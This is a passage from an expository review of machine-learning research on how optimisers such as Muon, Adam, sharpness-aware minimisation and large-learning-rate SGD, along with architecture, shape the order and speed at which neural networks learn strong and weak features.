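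With noise, the network again learns the strong mode first, but the weak mode takes only twice as long and starts growing immediately. In deeper networks, the factor √u becomes u^(1−1/D), where D is the number of weight matrices. As D increases, the equation approaches that of a two-layer network under gradient flow, and long delays return.

Jacobs and Burkholz also trained a two-layer linear network to reproduce a matrix with five modes. With all 2,000 examples in each batch, Muon learned the modes in parallel. With one example per batch, it learned them one after another, with longer delays than the theory predicts. The researchers suspect their noise model is too simple, because it makes the noise equally strong in every direction. Muon also learned the modes one after another when the researchers added momentum or changed the learning rate.

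The evidence from larger networks is less direct. The researchers measured the effective rank of the trained weights, which is roughly the number of singular values that matter in each matrix. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the effective rank of the matrix product that controls attention rose by about 42% from the smallest batches to the largest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or by 0.3% when the learning rate was scaled up too. These figures describe the networks at the end of training, so they don't show the order in which the networks learned features.

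Adam's steps also depend heavily on the signs of gradients, so small batches should make Adam more like SGD. This would fit Srećković and colleagues' finding that well-tuned SGD can match Adam when batches are small.

### Adam and the weaker direction

Muon evens out the singular directions of a weight matrix, whereas Adam evens out individual weights. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies how this difference affects the features a network uses. Its data has one class in a single cluster to the left of the origin and the other in two clusters to the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below. The horizontal coordinate x₁ separates the classes well, but the best boundary bends around the single cluster, so it also uses the vertical coordinate x₂.

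Gradient flow provably turns every hidden unit of a two-layer ReLU network towards the horizontal axis, so the network learns a straight vertical boundary and ignores x₂. Under sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, the units that respond to the right-hand class settle at 45° above or below the axis, and the boundary bends. For example, if a unit's gradient is 4 along x₁ and 1 along x₂, gradient descent moves the unit mostly along x₁, but sign descent moves it equally far along both axes.

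With the cluster positions from one of their simulations, the boundary x₁ = 0 misclassifies about 0.6% of examples. The bent boundary 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0, their approximation of the sign-descent solution, misclassifies about 0.07%. Their proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss that keeps falling as the outputs grow. It describes where the units end up but doesn't cover how long they take to get there.

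In experiments without these assumptions, Adam did better than SGD on six benchmark datasets with shortcuts, including Waterbirds and the images that join a digit to a photograph. But Adam could do worse than SGD in the bright-pixel experiment, so neither optimiser is safer against shortcuts in general. These results are compatible if the shortcut was the stronger feature in the benchmarks, as the digit certainly was in the joined images, but the weaker one when the pixel was dim.

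### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss by measuring the gradient at a different point. It takes a small step of length ρ uphill from the current weights, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ρ∇L(θ)/|∇L(θ)|).

Each step needs two gradients, so training takes about twice as long.

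*Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) compares SAM with gradient descent on a two-layer convolutional network, using data in which a weak feature appears in every example and a strong one in most. It proves that both methods learn the strong feature first, but that the gap between the features is smaller with SAM at every step early in training. In a simulation with one feature five times as strong as the other, gradient descent learned the strong feature at about step 250 and SAM at about step 450.

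Comparing the methods after equal numbers of steps favours SAM because it learns more slowly, and gradient descent with a lower learning rate would also have a smaller gap at any given early step. Another of their theorems avoids this problem by comparing single steps from the same weights, and shows that the weak feature makes up a larger share of the SAM step than of the gradient descent step. In the simulation, SAM's progress on the weak feature also overtook gradient descent's after about step 500.

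Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, extended the analysis to linear attention. When a head of size v begins to learn a direction of variance λ, it grows at approximately these rates:

- Gradient descent: dv/dt = λ²v²
- SAM: dv/dt = λ²v(v − r), where r = 2ρ/√3

SAM therefore slows down every feature. The researchers proved that it also makes the learning times more equal relative to their total, but the effect is tiny in their equations. For example, with variances of 1 and 0.5, a starting size of 0.01 and r = 0.005, the two directions take 98 and 394 units of time under gradient descent, and 137 and 548 under SAM, if early learning ends when v reaches 0.5λ^(−1/3). The ratio of the two times falls only from 4.017 to 4.012, and no value of r that the theorem allows brings it below 4. In their simulations,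 the drops in loss were visibly more even under SAM, so the equations for early training probably miss most of the effect.

### Reweighting the data instead

Both groups used this work to design a method that needs less computation and changes the data instead of the optimiser. Nguyen and colleagues train a network for a few epochs (passes through the data), then split each class into two clusters according to the network's outputs. They duplicate the cluster with the higher loss and restart training from scratch. On five image datasets, this duplicated 30% to 60% of the examples and reduced test error for both SGD and SAM. Duplicating random examples helped much less.

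Gangavarapu and colleagues applied the idea to fine-tuning language models on mathematics problems. They first trained a much smaller model for a third of an epoch and recorded its loss on each example at five checkpoints. They then duplicated the 38% of examples whose loss stayed high. This raised accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by up to 18% in relative terms, and it helped under both AdamW (a common variant of Adam) and Muon. Duplicating the same number of random examples made little difference, and duplicating easy ones reduced accuracy, so the extra training steps don't explain the gain.

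These controls are good evidence that the choice of examples matters, but weaker evidence that the method works by making the network learn features at more similar speeds. The experiments on real data measured accuracy and the loss on whole examples, not how fast the network learned each feature. An example can have a high loss because its features are rare, complex or ambiguous, and duplicating it gives extra weight to everything in it.

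### Large learning rates

Large learning rates can make reused examples more informative, but they can also change which features a network learns in another way. *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how overshooting can help a network learn a feature that would otherwise get too little gradient to be learned.

A simplified version of their network has a weight w for a strong feature, an output of w² and a target of 1. Each step adds k(1 − w²)w to w. When k is small, w settles at 1, the error disappears and the network can't learn any other feature from the example. When k = 1.2, w keeps alternating between 0.73 and 1.14, so the output alternates between 0.53 and 1.30, which is about 0.08 below the target on average.

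The errors don't cancel because the step is also proportional to w. The weight is larger when the output is too high, so a smaller error is enough to bring it back down. A weak feature in the same example grows in proportion to the shortfall. If it is a fifth the size of the strong feature, its weight changes at 1/25 of the rate, growing by about 0.4% per step and doubling about every 180 steps.

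Lu and colleagues trained a network on 16 examples. All of them contained the weak feature, and 14 also contained the strong one. With a learning rate of 1.2, the network learned the weak feature and classified 99.38% of test examples correctly. With a learning rate of 0.1, it made no progress on the weak feature and got 93.75%, the score expected if it guessed only on the eighth of test examples that lacked the strong feature. The simulation supports the mechanism, but in their theorem they assume that the oscillation continues rather than deriving it from the learning rate. The argument also depends on squared error, because cross-entropy loss doesn't penalise an output for being too high.

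### Simplicity without gradient descent

Another account is that the architecture favours simplicity, because most settings of a network's weights produce simple functions. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) argued for this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They drew random weights ten billion times for a small network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and a yes-or-no output. Some functions came up repeatedly, and these tended to be simple, in the sense that a compression algorithm could shorten their list of outputs. About 3 × 10³⁸ functions are possible with these inputs and output, so if random weights produced them all equally often, the same function would almost certainly never have come up twice.

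If simple functions fill most of the space of weights, even a method with no preference among the weights that fit the data will usually find a simple function. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni et al., 2023) tested this with guess-and-check training, which draws random weights until some happen to fit the training set. On very small training sets, the resulting networks did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD. The method can't be tested on much larger sets, because guessing labels at random in a two-class task would get 16 images all right only once in 65,536 attempts, and each further image halves the odds. A bias towards simple functions improves these odds, but not enough for thousands of images.

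For larger training sets, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) used an indirect method in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*. They estimated the probability that random weights fitting the training data would produce each possible labelling of a set of test images, then compared it with how often SGD produced that labelling. The two probabilities were strongly correlated, and the optimiser's settings had only a secondary effect. The estimate relies on formulas for infinitely wide networks, so it could miss effects that depend on how the internal features change during training.

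Peleg and Hein (2024) separated the optimiser's influence from the architecture's in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They compared random networks with SGD-trained ones, all of which fitted a small training set perfectly. Making the networks wider improved accuracy on new data only with SGD, so that benefit came from the optimiser. Making them deeper reduced accuracy in both cases, so that effect came from the architecture. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Redshift* that whether random networks favour simple functions depends on components such as ReLU units, and that other designs can favour complex functions. The experiment with 49 pairings also counts against a purely architectural account, because SGD and spectral descent found different functions when training the same network to fit the same data.

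The preference of random weights for simple functions can't explain when a network learns each feature, however much it helps determine the final function. Guess-and-check training has no learning curve, because a network goes from untrained to fully fitted in a single draw. Researchers could accept random weights at lower and lower losses and record which features appear at each level, but that would give an order without learning times, and the order would be the same for every optimiser.

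The architecture affects learning times through the gradient. Narrower activation functions speed up the learning of high frequencies, and extra attention heads shorten plateaus. The optimiser then determines how differences in the gradient affect learning speed. In the two-layer linear network with correlation strengths of 4 and 1, gradient flow and spectral descent end at the same function, but gradient flow learns the strong mode first and spectral descent finishes learning the weak one first. The final function therefore can't determine the order.
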